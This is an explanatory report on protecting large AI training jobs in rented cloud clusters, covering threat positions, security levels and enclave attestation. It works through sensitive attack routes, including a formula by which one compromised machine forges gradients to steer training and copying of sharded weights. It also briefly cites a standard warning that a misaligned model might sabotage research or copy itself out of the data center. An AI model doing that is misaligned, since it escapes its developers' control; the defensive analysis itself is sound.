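# Securing AI training in the cloud against compromised instances with secure enclaves, access controls and audit logs

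## How a shared training cluster works and where it can be compromised

Training an AI model means adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model performs well on its training data. For large models, this takes hundreds or thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs) working together for weeks or months. Many developers rent the GPUs from general cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, or from "neoclouds," newer firms that mainly rent out GPUs. The developer's code, data and weights then sit on hardware that another company runs and other customers also use.

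A cloud instance is one rented machine, either a virtual machine or a whole physical server. A tenant is a customer who shares infrastructure with other customers. The host is the physical server and the provider's software on it. The security question is what an attacker can do after taking over one instance, and how far secure enclaves, access controls and audit logs limit the damage.

As an example, a tenant might rent 64 instances with eight GPUs each, 512 GPUs in all, to train a single model, while an attacker controls one of the instances. This size is realistic. *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) lists 512 GPUs among the four most common cluster sizes, and *INTELLECT-3* (2025), an openly documented model, was trained on 64 machines with 512 GPUs in total over two months. The most detailed measurements come from Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026),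 which covers a slightly smaller cluster of 63 eight-GPU machines, 60 for training and three spare, on which a Korean developer trained a model with 102 billion weights.

### One training step

At the start of a step, each machine takes its own batch of training examples, which come from storage servers that all 64 machines reach over a network. Lablup found that each machine loaded about 200 GB of checkpoint and training data into its own memory in the first 25 minutes of a session. After that, reads from the storage servers fell almost to zero.

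The GPUs run the batch through the model (the forward pass), measure the error, and then work backward to compute gradients. A gradient is the direction and amount by which each weight should change to reduce the error.

The training method determines how much of the model each GPU holds. In the simplest method, which Feng, Constable and Mao (2022) describe in a tutorial for the training software PyTorch, every GPU keeps a full copy. The largest models do not fit on one GPU, so developers split, or "shard," them. The *INTELLECT-3* team split its model over 64 GPUs and ran eight such groups in parallel. Splitting a model of 100 billion two-byte weights (200 GB) this way puts about 3 GB on each GPU and 25 GB on each machine.

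The GPUs cannot compute with fragments of the weights, so under the sharding method in PyTorch's *torch.distributed.fsdp.fully_shard* (2024), the software assembles the complete weights of one part of the model, typically a layer, from all the GPUs in the group just before that part runs. It normally discards this complete copy afterward and assembles it again for the backward pass.

Next, the GPUs combine their gradients so that every copy of the model changes in the same way. An exchange in which many GPUs pool their results is called a collective operation. Inside one machine, the eight GPUs communicate over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs. Between machines, they use InfiniBand, a specialized high-speed network, or fast Ethernet. Each machine in Lablup's cluster had eight InfiniBand ports with a combined capacity of 3.2 terabits per second. A single slow machine stalls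 the whole job because all the others wait for it.

Each GPU then updates the weights it stores, and the next step starts. At longer intervals the job saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and training state, so that a crash does not lose weeks of work. During the main phase of training, Lablup recorded a checkpoint about every two and a quarter hours. The data, about 20 GB per machine and 1.3 TB across the cluster, moved from GPU memory to a buffer in the machine's ordinary memory and then to the storage servers.

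### The parts outside the tenant's control

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, divides an AI data center into four zones. The computing zone holds the GPUs, and the storage zone holds the datasets and checkpoints. Users and outside data enter through the access zone, and administrators run everything from the management zone. A training job depends on all four zones, but the tenant usually administers only part of the computing zone.

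On each server, the provider may run a hypervisor, the program that creates virtual machines and assigns them processors, memory and GPUs. Without special hardware protection, whoever controls the hypervisor can read the memory of every virtual machine on that server.

The control plane is the software that schedules jobs, configures machines and grants permissions across the cluster's servers. The usual choices are Slurm, a job scheduler from scientific computing, and Kubernetes, a system for managing containers. Patel and Nishball estimated in 2024 that 70% of neocloud customers wanted Slurm and 20% Kubernetes. The control plane is a very attractive target because its ordinary function is to start programs on other machines, so an attacker who controls it does not need to break into each machine separately. Several companies may also share the running of a cluster. Five organizations jointly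 operated Lablup's cluster, including the cloud operator, the model developer and the storage supplier, and all of them used a common monitoring system.

Tenants often share the storage servers and network switches too, in which case their separation depends on configuration. Patel and Nishball describe the standard methods. On Ethernet, the provider assigns each tenant a virtual network (VLAN). On InfiniBand, it uses partition keys, and only machines with the same key can communicate. For storage, an access policy ties each volume to one tenant.

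NVLink has traditionally stayed inside a single machine, such as an ordinary eight-GPU server, but this is changing. In NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 systems, it connects 72 GPUs in 18 separate compute trays across a whole rack. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) discusses these systems at length.

Each server also contains at least one computer that its main operating system does not control. The baseboard management controller, a small processor on the motherboard with its own network connection, lets technicians monitor, restart and repair the server remotely. Guo and Tomlinson note that it can change startup settings and install firmware, the low-level software built into hardware components. Malicious firmware can remain even after the operating system is completely reinstalled.

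Many servers have a second such computer, a programmable network card also called a data processing unit (DPU). Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) explain in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* that NVIDIA's BlueField card has its own processor cores, memory, Linux system and management port. Providers use it to run firewalls and to keep tenants' networks apart. But NVIDIA's default settings treat the server's administrator as trusted, and on a rented physical server the administrator is often the tenant. Unless the provider chooses NVIDIA's stricter mode, an attacker with administrator rights on the server may be able to reach the card meant to contain the attack. Not every cluster has these cards. Patel and Nishball advised neoclouds in 2024 to leave them out to save money.

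### Containers, virtual machines and whole servers

Tenants share different parts of a server depending on what they rent. A container is a packaged program with its own files and a restricted view of the machine, but it runs on the host's operating system kernel, the core that controls the hardware. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and the hypervisor separates it from the others on the server. A tenant can also rent the whole server, either with a single virtual machine or as "bare metal," with no hypervisor.

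| What the tenant rents | What separates it from other tenants on the server | What it still shares |
|---|---|---|
| A container on a shared server | The host's kernel and container software | Kernel, drivers and physical hardware, plus the networks, storage and control plane |
| A virtual machine on a shared server | The hypervisor | Hypervisor and physical hardware, plus the networks, storage and control plane |
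| A whole server with one virtual machine | No other tenant is present | Networks, storage and control plane; the provider still runs the hypervisor |
| A whole server, bare metal | No other tenant is present | Networks, storage and control plane; later tenants inherit the hardware and its firmware |

These are typical cases, but a provider can give a tenant a private control plane or dedicated storage. It can also run containers inside virtual machines, so that an attacker who escapes a container still has to get past the hypervisor.

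Large training jobs usually run on whole servers. Patel and Nishball observed that providers rent out this type of GPU server only as a complete machine, so two customers never share one at the same time. Providers disagree about whether to run virtual machines on these servers. According to Nanos, Nishball and Shen, CoreWeave and Oracle favor bare metal for performance, which requires them to move networking, storage and security functions onto DPUs. Nebius and Crusoe use lightweight virtual machines, which start faster and, by their account, give cleaner isolation. Nanos and colleagues reported in August 2026 that the largest AI developers generally take bare metal and give the provider's staff only read access to their systems.

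If the tenant with 64 instances has whole servers, the attacker has no neighbor on the same machine to spy on, but can still try to reach other systems through the networks, the storage servers and the control plane. The server itself is another route, because another customer will eventually use it. Guo and Tomlinson warn that a later tenant may find remnants of sensitive data if the provider does not properly clear GPU memory. Nanos and colleagues point out that reinstalling a server's operating system does not reinstall the one on its network card.

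### What one instance holds

A compromised instance gives an attacker access to much more than one sixty-fourth of the job.

Credentials are the most immediately useful items to an attacker. Training machines have to connect to the storage servers, the scheduler and each other without anyone typing a password, so they keep keys and access tokens on disk or in memory. The *INTELLECT-3* team used shared storage to allow passwordless login between all its machines. Patel and Nishball recommend giving the user the same home directory on every machine, so that the training code is automatically available everywhere. Researchers expect these conveniences, but where a job is set up this way, an attacker with the user's rights on one instance can probably log in to the other 63, and a training script changed on one machine will run on all of them the next time the job starts.

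An attacker who compromises an instance can also reach the training data. Lablup's measurements show that part of the data is in the instance's memory, and the instance normally has permission to read the rest from storage.

At rest, the instance in the example holds only 25 GB of the model's 200 GB of weights. But with PyTorch's sharding method, every layer passes through each GPU in complete form during every step. An attacker with full control of the machine could copy the layers one by one and have the entire model after a single forward pass. The copy would fit easily in ordinary memory; Lablup's machines, for example, had two tebibytes (about 2,200 GB) each. This is an inference from how the software works, not a description of an actual theft. It does not apply if the developer divides the model into stages that stay on separate machines, because each machine then handles only its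 own stage. Even then, the checkpoints on the storage servers together contain the full model, and a job that can resume from them must be able to read them.

Finally, the instance takes part in collective operations, in which the other machines add its gradients to their own without checking that they were computed correctly. A normal machine contributes one sixty-fourth of the average, but simple addition doesn't limit the size of any single contribution, and the total doesn't show which machine distorted it. An attacker could therefore damage the model, or try to steer it, without compromising the other 63 machines.

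According to PyTorch's *SECURITY.md*, the distributed training functions that carry this traffic have no authorization step, send messages unencrypted and accept connections from anywhere. Anyone who can reach the network can run code with the privileges of the user who started the job. PyTorch's developers left out these protections for speed and intend the functions only for trusted internal networks.

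The network hardware has a related weakness. Fast clusters use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads or writes another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025) explains that such a request needs only a valid key and a memory address. Because the request bypasses the usual software checks, a stolen key can let an attacker copy data at high speed without detection.

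### Enclaves, access controls and audit logs

The three defenses answer different questions about a compromised machine.

- **Who can read memory?** An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a hardware-isolated environment whose memory the host cannot read or alter. It protects data while a program is using it, when encryption on disk or on the network no longer helps.
- **Who may act?** An access control is a rule that determines which users, programs and machines may perform which actions on which resources. It can, for example, let a training job write new checkpoints but not delete old ones.
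- **What was done?** An audit log is a record of who performed which action, on what and when. Investigators use it to reconstruct an intrusion, so its value depends on whether the attacker could have changed it.

Secure enclaves, access controls and audit logs cannot replace one another. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's enclave technology for GPUs, describes the typical arrangement. The provider assigns a physical GPU to a confidential virtual machine, which is an entire virtual machine running inside an enclave. This machine holds all the sensitive code and data before they move to the GPU and has full rights to configure the GPU. The arrangement is meant to keep out an attacker who controls the host. It does much less against an attacker who broke in through a flaw in the tenant's own software, because that attacker is already inside the enclave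 and can read whatever the training job can read. Attestation, a hardware-signed statement of what software the machine started with, does not by itself reveal a later break-in.

In that second case, the tenant has to rely on access controls to limit where the attacker can go next and on audit logs to find out where the attacker went. Ordinary monitoring is a poor substitute for these logs. Lablup's system collected about 750 metrics at 30-second intervals, including temperatures, hardware errors and network traffic. Metrics like these can show that a machine wrote 20 GB to storage, but an audit log would also have to show which account wrote it and to which file.

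## What threat analyses and security standards say an attacker can do

How much enclaves, access controls and audit logs help depends on where the attacker starts. The attacker may be a neighboring tenant (another customer of the same provider) or have code running inside the victim's own job. The attacker may also control the host or the control plane, as a dishonest employee of the provider could, or have physical access to the hardware.

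The table applies these four positions to the training job on 64 machines, assuming the tenant rents whole servers and does not use enclaves. The entries follow from how such clusters work and are not counts of real attacks.

| Attacker's position | Stealing weights | Stealing data | Corrupting the model | Halting the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighboring tenant | Needs a flaw or configuration error in the shared network, storage or control plane | Needs the same kind of flaw | Needs a flaw that allows writing as well as reading | May overload shared switches or storage |
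| Code inside the job | Can copy layers as they pass through the GPUs, or read checkpoints | Can read whatever the job can read | Can send false gradients or alter checkpoints | Can stall one machine, which holds up the rest |
| Host or control plane | Can read memory through the hypervisor, or start a program that copies the weights | Can use the same methods | Can change code or checkpoints for the whole job | Can cancel the job or switch machines off |
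| Physical access | May succeed with probes, stolen drives or a planted device | May succeed with the same tools | May tamper with hardware or firmware | Can cut power or cables |

### How attackers reach each position

A neighboring tenant starts with the least access. Guo and Tomlinson warn of data leaks between tenants, "noisy neighbors" whose heavy use of shared resources slows other customers down, and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from by-products of computing such as timing or power use. A tenant on a shared server may also try to break out of its container or virtual machine into the host. When customers rent whole servers, the threat may come from an earlier customer. Full access to a bare-metal server makes it feasible to attack the UEFI, the firmware that starts the machine. Malicious code there can survive replacing the hard drive, so it could still be present when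 the next customer arrives.

An attacker may be able to get code into the victim's job without breaking into any machine, because the developer may install it unknowingly. Guo and Tomlinson cite a December 2022 attack on PyTorch through a malicious software package called torchtriton. In 2024, a criminal group called NullBulge planted malicious code on Hugging Face and GitHub, where developers download models and software. Someone with a stolen password, a dishonest employee, or the tenant's own AI systems could also get code into the job. Guo and Tomlinson count autonomous AI agents as insiders, and Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, warn that a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, might sabotage research or copy itself out of the data center.

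An attacker inside the job can easily halt the run, and the halt may look like an accident. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in the largest AI data centers fails daily, sometimes hourly, and that one machine's failure can stop a training run of several weeks. Checkpoints limit the loss, but only if the job runs long enough to save one. With checkpoints as far apart as in Lablup's cluster, an attacker who crashed one machine every two hours could prevent all progress until the operators identified and replaced that machine.

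An attacker who controls the host or control plane has power over many machines at once. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) warns that a compromise of management systems can spread across a cluster, and recommends giving the management network the strictest protection in the data center. Attackers can get in through baseboard management controllers, the small processors used for remote maintenance. According to Guo and Tomlinson, researchers have found flaws in these controllers that leak credentials, allow full remote access, or let an attacker move on to the server itself. A provider's administrator may not need such a flaw, because the job already comes with the necessary access.

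*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research organization RAND, lists physical attacks ranging from planted devices and break-ins to military takeover. Some need only cheap tools, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a computer, while others require a state's resources. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the US think tank IAPS, highlights tampering with chips, cables or cooling equipment before installation. It also says that today's AI hardware is poorly defended against side-channel attacks and that outside researchers struggle to study the problem because the designs are secret. Later sections describe physical attacks that researchers have carried out in the laboratory.

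### How one machine can control the average

Simple averaging puts no limit on any one machine's contribution, so a single attacker can disturb the result or, with enough information, set it exactly.

Suppose that N machines each send a gradient for one weight, and that an attacker on the last machine wants the average to equal a target, *t*. The attacker sends N times the target, minus the sum of the other machines' gradients:

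false gradient = N × *t* − (sum of the other gradients)

When the software adds up all N contributions, the other gradients cancel out and leave N × *t*. Dividing by N gives *t*, the result the attacker wanted.

For example, suppose three honest machines send gradients of 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8 for one weight, which add up to 3.0. If a fourth honest machine sent 1.0, the average would be 1.0. An attacker on the fourth machine who wants an average of −1.0 sends 4 × (−1.0) − 3.0 = −7.0. The total is then −4.0 and the average is −1.0, so the weight moves in the opposite direction from the one the honest machines computed. If there were 64 machines and the 63 honest ones each sent 1.0, the attacker would send −127 to get the same average. The attacker can repeat the calculation for every weight in the model.

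To control the average exactly, an attacker must know the sum of the other gradients before sending a reply. An attacker who doesn't know the sum can roughly estimate it from their own machine's honest gradient, which resembles the others. If the attacker in the four-machine example guesses 3.3 instead of 3.0 and sends −7.3, the average is −1.075, close to the target of −1.

A value of −127 among values near 1.0 is conspicuous if anyone looks at the individual contributions. Many training programs cap the size of the combined gradient, but usually after averaging, so the cap shortens the step without correcting its direction. An attacker can also make small changes over many steps. Adding 0.64 to one machine's honest gradient shifts the average of 64 machines by 0.01, whatever the others send. A bias of this size may be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation, because honest gradients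 also differ when machines work on different examples. The shifts could add up over thousands of steps.

One defense, robust aggregation, combines the gradients by a rule that limits the effect of a few false values. The simplest such rule is to take the median, which is the middle value in a sorted list, or the average of the middle two when the count is even. In the example, the median of −7.0, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 is 0.9. It would still be 0.9 if the attacker sent minus one million, and an enormous positive number would raise it only to 1.1.

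A sum is easy to compute across a network because software can add each gradient to a running total and then discard it. A median takes more memory because it requires all 64 values for the same weight in one place, and it cannot use the fast summing operations built into training software.

Using the median also wastes information. If gradients from honest machines follow a bell curve, the median of a large group has about 1.57 times the variance of the mean, so matching the mean's precision would take roughly 57% more examples per step. The median can also discard useful information from rare examples. If only one of five machines receives an unusual example, the gradients for a given weight might be 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10. The average is 2, but the median is 0, so the model learns nothing from the example.

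Even then, the median fails if the attacker controls most of the machines, which could happen quickly if one machine's credentials open all the others. It also doesn't protect the weights stored on a compromised machine. In the example job, each machine supplies its share of the model to the seven others in its group. An attacker could change those weights directly, without sending false gradients.

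Operators already face an accidental version of this problem. Guo and Tomlinson describe silent data corruption, in which a defective chip produces wrong results without reporting an error. Remedies include testing hardware in advance, checking results in software and repeating some calculations. Repeating calculations could also expose a malicious machine, but testing in advance probably would not, because an attacker can behave correctly until the test ends.

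### Where the security levels come from

Most discussion of how well AI companies should protect their models uses five security levels from the 2024 RAND report. Each level describes a system that can probably stop attackers of a given strength, and each includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access controls and an access log for sensitive assets |
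| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks | Logs of all sensitive interactions; encryption keys in a management system |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people for sensitive access; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Enclaves, where available; limits on output and protection of logs, both in hardware; four independent layers |
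| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

The researchers began with 38 "attack vectors," or methods that could help an attacker steal weights. They included a method if they found evidence of real-world use, if several experts reported that it had been used secretly, or if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge. They interviewed 32 people, including 14 staff members of leading AI companies and six government security specialists.

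The experts then helped to rate, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), how feasible each method was for five categories of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. Eight of the 38 methods scored 1 for the three weaker categories but higher for state attackers, so a company that prepares only for criminals may overlook those methods. The researchers assigned each defense to the lowest level at which attackers could feasibly use the method it counters, then revised the levels in further consultations.

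The scores are less precise than they look. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and RAND describes the published figures as a conceptual "center of mass" rather than mathematical averages. RAND also assumes the victim is an average technology company with SL1 security, so the scores do not measure how much harder an attack becomes when a cloud tenant adds enclaves or better access controls.

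The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking, such as exploiting software flaws and stealing credentials, and they generally considered insiders a major risk. They overwhelmingly supported enclaves as a next step for protecting weights, although in mid-2024 RAND did not consider the technology ready for production. They disagreed much more about side-channel attacks, physical intrusion and the abilities of states. Some thought SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about whether egress limits, which cap how fast data can leave, would prevent theft at an acceptable cost.

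The 2024 report covers only the theft of weights, not poisoned training data, sabotage or the theft of other secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the method to research ideas, with 44 attack vectors and five corresponding levels. Ideas are harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and some can be explained in a brief conversation. A compromised training machine usually holds the training code, which is tiny compared with the weights, so the model's size does not make the ideas behind it harder to steal.

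### Later analyses and standards

Guo and Tomlinson's draft for NIST, which was open for public comment from July to September 2026, covers a wider range of harms, including data poisoning and interrupted training. They compared AI data centers with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already had security guidance, and looked for threats that the differences create. The draft does not rate how likely each threat is.

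They describe a three-way "Trust Dilemma" in shared data centers. Users want to keep their data private, model owners want to protect their weights, and operators have to protect the data center from malicious tenants. Anthropic, an AI developer, describes a similar problem for inference, the use of a trained model, where the company hosting the service wants to assure model owners and users that it cannot read their weights or data. The dilemma is simpler for the tenant with 64 machines, who owns both the model and the data and mainly needs protection from the provider and its other customers. It becomes three-way again if, say, a hospital lets the tenant train on patient records, because the hospital then has to trust both the tenant and the provider.

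Operators also have a legitimate reason to read a tenant's memory, because they cannot easily check it for malicious code otherwise. Guo and Tomlinson recommend combining enclaves with "zero trust," an approach that continuously checks every user, device and program instead of trusting those already inside the network.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, examined widely used security standards for assumptions that do not hold in AI training. It found that many remain useful but were not designed for training clusters. For example, conventional defenses mainly cover traffic entering and leaving a data center, whereas most of the traffic in a training cluster flows between machines inside it, often too fast for ordinary inspection tools. Existing standards also include too little on protecting checkpoints. Responding to an intrusion is also harder, because isolating a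 suspicious machine may stop an expensive job.

These findings come from an analysis of data centers with one owner and one tenant. The gaps probably apply to rented clusters too, since the hardware is similar, but the analysis does not cover the additional risk from other tenants.

The think tank recommended extending NIST's general catalog of security controls to AI training. A month later, in March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues published a first draft that does this for SL5. The draft came from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group whose technical work involved about 100 people, including security engineers from leading AI companies and data center operators. Its 43 controls cover only measures that take years to prepare, such as new buildings, hardware and staff vetting, so a complete standard would need many more controls.

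The draft assumes an attack operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's existing infrastructure. To stop it, the draft calls for a network with no outside connections. Machines that handle the weights would sit in a still more isolated part of that network, called a "Weight Enclave." Here "enclave" means a group of machines in a single building, rather than the hardware-isolated memory the word usually refers to. Only tested and cryptographically signed code could run there, and researchers could not program on the machines interactively. Two people would have to approve sensitive operations, and anyone without the highest internal clearance would need an escort to enter.

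Thiergart and colleagues also want each GPU to prevent even an attacker with full control of the host from reading its memory or installing unsigned firmware. They found that current commercial products don't meet this requirement, partly because manufacturers exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist. Another gap is that an attacker might combine individually permitted operations to move secret data out.

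### What expert judgment can and cannot establish

These analyses are good at identifying routes that a defender might overlook, and they can rank dangers at least roughly. But an expert's opinion that an attack is feasible does not show how often it happens, and none of these analyses measures how many training clusters attackers have entered or what they did there.

Public records cannot easily fill the gap. Many of the national security specialists RAND interviewed said most of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. According to IAPS, most AI companies have no duty to report security incidents, and OpenAI did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it believed the attacker was acting alone. Counting only known attacks would therefore understate the danger, but experts' estimates of the unreported attacks may be wrong.

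The reports' agreement is also weaker evidence than it appears, because they draw on some of the same people and ideas. RAND and the SL5 Task Force both thank Jason Clinton of Anthropic, Vijay Bolina, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Phil Venables, formerly of Google Cloud. The task force also took its security levels from RAND.

### Shared clouds or dedicated sites

The most important difference between the analyses is whether they try to make shared infrastructure safer or to eliminate sharing. Guo and Tomlinson assume data centers will be shared and recommend ways to make them safer. RAND's lower security levels are compatible with renting. RAND says in its 2024 report that organizations gain a variety of protections simply by using modern cloud providers, and its SL3 measures allow for a secure cloud network.

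SL4 is harder to reach in a rented cluster. At that level, RAND would no longer rely on software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, and it suggests companies may have to change how data centers are set up. An ordinary tenant cannot redesign a provider's data center or inspect the source code behind all its hardware. A large customer might be able to negotiate some of this, especially for a section of the data center it does not share.

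All the designs suggest using dedicated sites to defend against the most capable states. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve and saw no feasible way to use standard products and practices to defend an internet-connected system against a determined, capable state. Thiergart and colleagues' requirements would keep unrelated customers off any network connected to the protected models and prevent provider staff without the highest clearance from working there unsupervised, though they do not explicitly forbid renting.

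None of the analyses tests a shared cloud against a state attacker, so they do not prove that it must fail. The disagreement is partly about how far enclaves can replace other protections. If enclaves worked perfectly, a tenant would have much less reason to care who owned the building or rented the neighboring machines. RAND lists them as one of many measures at SL4, and Thiergart and colleagues still want walls, guards and an isolated network around better hardware than manufacturers now sell. These demands are probably excessive for a tenant mainly concerned about criminals or a curious employee of the provider. But if a powerful government badly wants a developer's model, renting part of a shared cluster is hard to justify on the experts' assumptions.

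A dedicated site does not guarantee safety either. IAPS concluded that AI data centers in general are "not on track" to withstand advanced states, and noted that foreign hackers often breach even high-security government systems. RAND's assessments mostly assume a foreign attacker working in secret, but it warns that protecting weights is much harder where the local intelligence services are willing to use state power against companies in their own country.

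Training is also harder to isolate than inference. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that companies could already build SL5 sites with proven technology, but only to run models they have finished training. These sites would use fixed software, limited connections and devices that let data travel in only one direction, but researchers developing a model need to change their code often and bring in new data. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether suitable GPUs will arrive in time, and whether developers could still split a training job across sites if they had to carry large data transfers between them on encrypted drives.

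## How secure enclaves protect a training job

A secure enclave should let a tenant use a rented machine without trusting the company that runs it. The tenant withholds the model's decryption key until the machine supplies signed evidence of what software it booted.

For AI training, the usual enclave is a confidential virtual machine with GPUs attached. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or AMD's SEV-SNP protects the virtual machine, and NVIDIA's GPU confidential mode extends the protection to the GPUs. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* explains that GPU confidential mode does not work on its own. The largest AI developers generally prefer bare metal, and a tenant on bare metal would have to put a virtual machine on the server before using GPU confidential mode.

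### From power-on to the first training step

Suppose one of the tenant's 64 machines has to resume training from a checkpoint. The checkpoint is stored encrypted on the provider's servers, and the tenant controls the key. The tenant has also prepared a system image with the operating system, GPU drivers and training code, and has calculated its measurements, which are cryptographic hashes that change if anyone alters the software.

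When the host launches the virtual machine, the CPU's security hardware measures the software as it loads. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a NIST draft, explains that the report on these measurements can cover the firmware, operating system and application code. The hardware signs the report with a key that the processor's manufacturer vouches for. The host cannot forge this signature, so it cannot pass off an altered image as the approved one.

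Each of the eight GPUs also goes through a secure boot. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a small security processor on the GPU starts first and checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware that manages the rest of the chip. The driver inside the virtual machine and the GPU then agree on a shared secret, from which they derive the keys for all later traffic between them.

Next, the GPU produces its own attestation report. NVIDIA burns a unique secret into each chip during manufacturing, and the GPU combines this secret with its firmware measurements to create the key that signs the report. A verifier program traces a chain of five certificates back to NVIDIA, using its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It checks online whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates, then compares the report's 64 measurement records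 with the reference values NVIDIA publishes for that driver and firmware.

Now the machine can request the key. Bartock and colleagues give a worked example for a virtual machine that uses Intel TDX:

1. The program that needs the key creates a public and a private key. It keeps the private one and includes the public one in its request for attestation.
2. Intel's attestation service checks the CPU's evidence and returns a token that contains the public key.
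3. The program sends the token to a key broker, which compares the values in it with the approved ones.
4. The broker requests the model's key from a key management system, which applies a separate policy of its own.
5. The broker encrypts the model's key so that only the holder of the private key can recover it.
6. The program recovers the key and decrypts the model inside the enclave.

This example has no GPU, but NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a similar sequence in which the attestation service can also send GPU evidence to NVIDIA for checking. Both designs are for running finished models, but a training machine can obtain its key in the same way. It then reads its part of the checkpoint, decrypts it in protected memory and sends the weights to the GPUs over an encrypted path, after which the first training step can begin.

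The machine needs encryption again whenever it saves a checkpoint, because the storage servers are outside the enclave.

### What the verifier has to check

A valid signature shows that an attestation report came from genuine hardware, but the hardware may still be running vulnerable or malicious software, so the verifier has to check more than the signature.

| Check | What could happen without it |
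|---|---|
| Certificates and revocation | An attacker could use an imitation device, or a real one whose keys have leaked |
| Firmware versions | The machine could run authentic firmware with a known flaw |
| Software measurements | The host could start an altered image that copies the weights |
| Security settings | Someone could leave debugging on or GPU confidential mode off |
| Freshness | An attacker could submit an old report from before a change |
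| Binding of GPU to virtual machine | A report from one GPU could vouch for another |
| Identity of the requesting program | A different program on the same machine could obtain the key |

Firmware versions matter because manufacturers sometimes sign flawed firmware, usually before anyone has found the flaw. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025; an earlier version of *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*) points out that secure boot cannot rule out vulnerable or revoked firmware. The tenant has to set a minimum version and raise it as fixes appear. But the provider normally installs the updates, so if the tenant raises the minimum too early, some of the 64 machines may be unable to rejoin the job.

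To check that a report is recent, a verifier can send the machine a random number, called a nonce, which the hardware must include in the signed report. A report containing that number cannot be older than the request. The public key in Bartock and colleagues' example gives some protection against reuse, because anyone who resubmits an old token receives a key that only the original program can decrypt, but it does not show how old the evidence is.

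Binding is harder because two genuine reports do not prove that the CPU and GPU are connected. A malicious host could forward a report from a fully updated GPU while connecting the virtual machine to one with vulnerable firmware. The verifier has to tie the GPU's report to the encrypted session that the virtual machine will use. For example, approved software inside the virtual machine can check the GPU over that session, while the CPU's report shows that this software was present at launch. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system in which a remote party checks both reports, and the GPU does not release its session keys until the chain of evidence passes.

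Identifying the requesting program is particularly hard on Kubernetes. *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, a post by Confidential AI, which sells such a system, notes that an attestation covers only what the machine measures at launch, and Kubernetes starts its containers later. If the enclave holds a whole Kubernetes machine, two different containers on it have identical attestations, and a broker that relies on launch measurements alone would give either of them the other's secrets. The broker therefore also needs evidence of which container is making the request. NVIDIA's design avoids some of this difficulty by giving each pod, a small group of containers, its own confidential virtual machine.

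The tenant also has to decide who runs the verifier and the key broker. If the provider runs both, a dishonest administrator could approve a machine that should fail verification, so the tenant is again trusting the provider. The tenant can run the broker elsewhere, but still depends on Intel, AMD and NVIDIA for certificates and reference values.

### Memory encryption in Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP

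Both technologies encrypt each virtual machine's private memory with a separate temporary key. The memory controller, part of the processor chip, encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back. The program works on unencrypted data inside the processor, so it needs no changes. Someone who removes a memory chip or copies its contents gets only encrypted data.

Encryption alone would not stop a malicious host from changing memory it cannot read. For example, the host could save an encrypted page and later put the old copy back in the same place. The page would decrypt correctly, and the program might continue with outdated values. The two technologies therefore also control access to each page.

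With SEV-SNP, the hypervisor still allocates memory, but the processor keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each page and blocks the hypervisor from writing to pages it does not own. With TDX, a software module signed by Intel sits between the hypervisor and the virtual machine and manages the private memory. The tenant has to trust the processor and its firmware in both cases, and also Intel's module when using TDX.

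Ordinary devices such as network cards cannot read the private memory either. To send data out, the virtual machine encrypts it in software and copies it to shared memory that the device can reach. This works well for a disk or network card, which only has to store or forward the data. But a GPU has to compute on the data, so it must decrypt the data and keep it safe from the host.

### GPU confidential mode

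In confidential mode, the GPU sets aside most of its memory, around 90% in Gu and colleagues' example, as a protected region. A hardware firewall blocks the host from this region and from most of the GPU's control registers, which hold the chip's operating settings. Unlike CPU memory, the region is not encrypted. Gu and colleagues explain that GPU memory sits in the same package as the processor, and that NVIDIA considers it impractical for an attacker to open the package and probe the connections. Leaving the memory unencrypted also lets the GPU run at almost full speed.

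The CPU and GPU communicate over PCIe, the standard connection for devices inside a server, and NVIDIA assumes an attacker may be able to read or alter this traffic. Data therefore travels through a "bounce buffer," an area of ordinary memory that both sides can reach:

1. Software in the virtual machine encrypts the data and puts it in the buffer.
2. The GPU's copy engine, the part that moves data, fetches it.
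3. The copy engine checks that nobody has changed the data, decrypts it and places it in the protected region.

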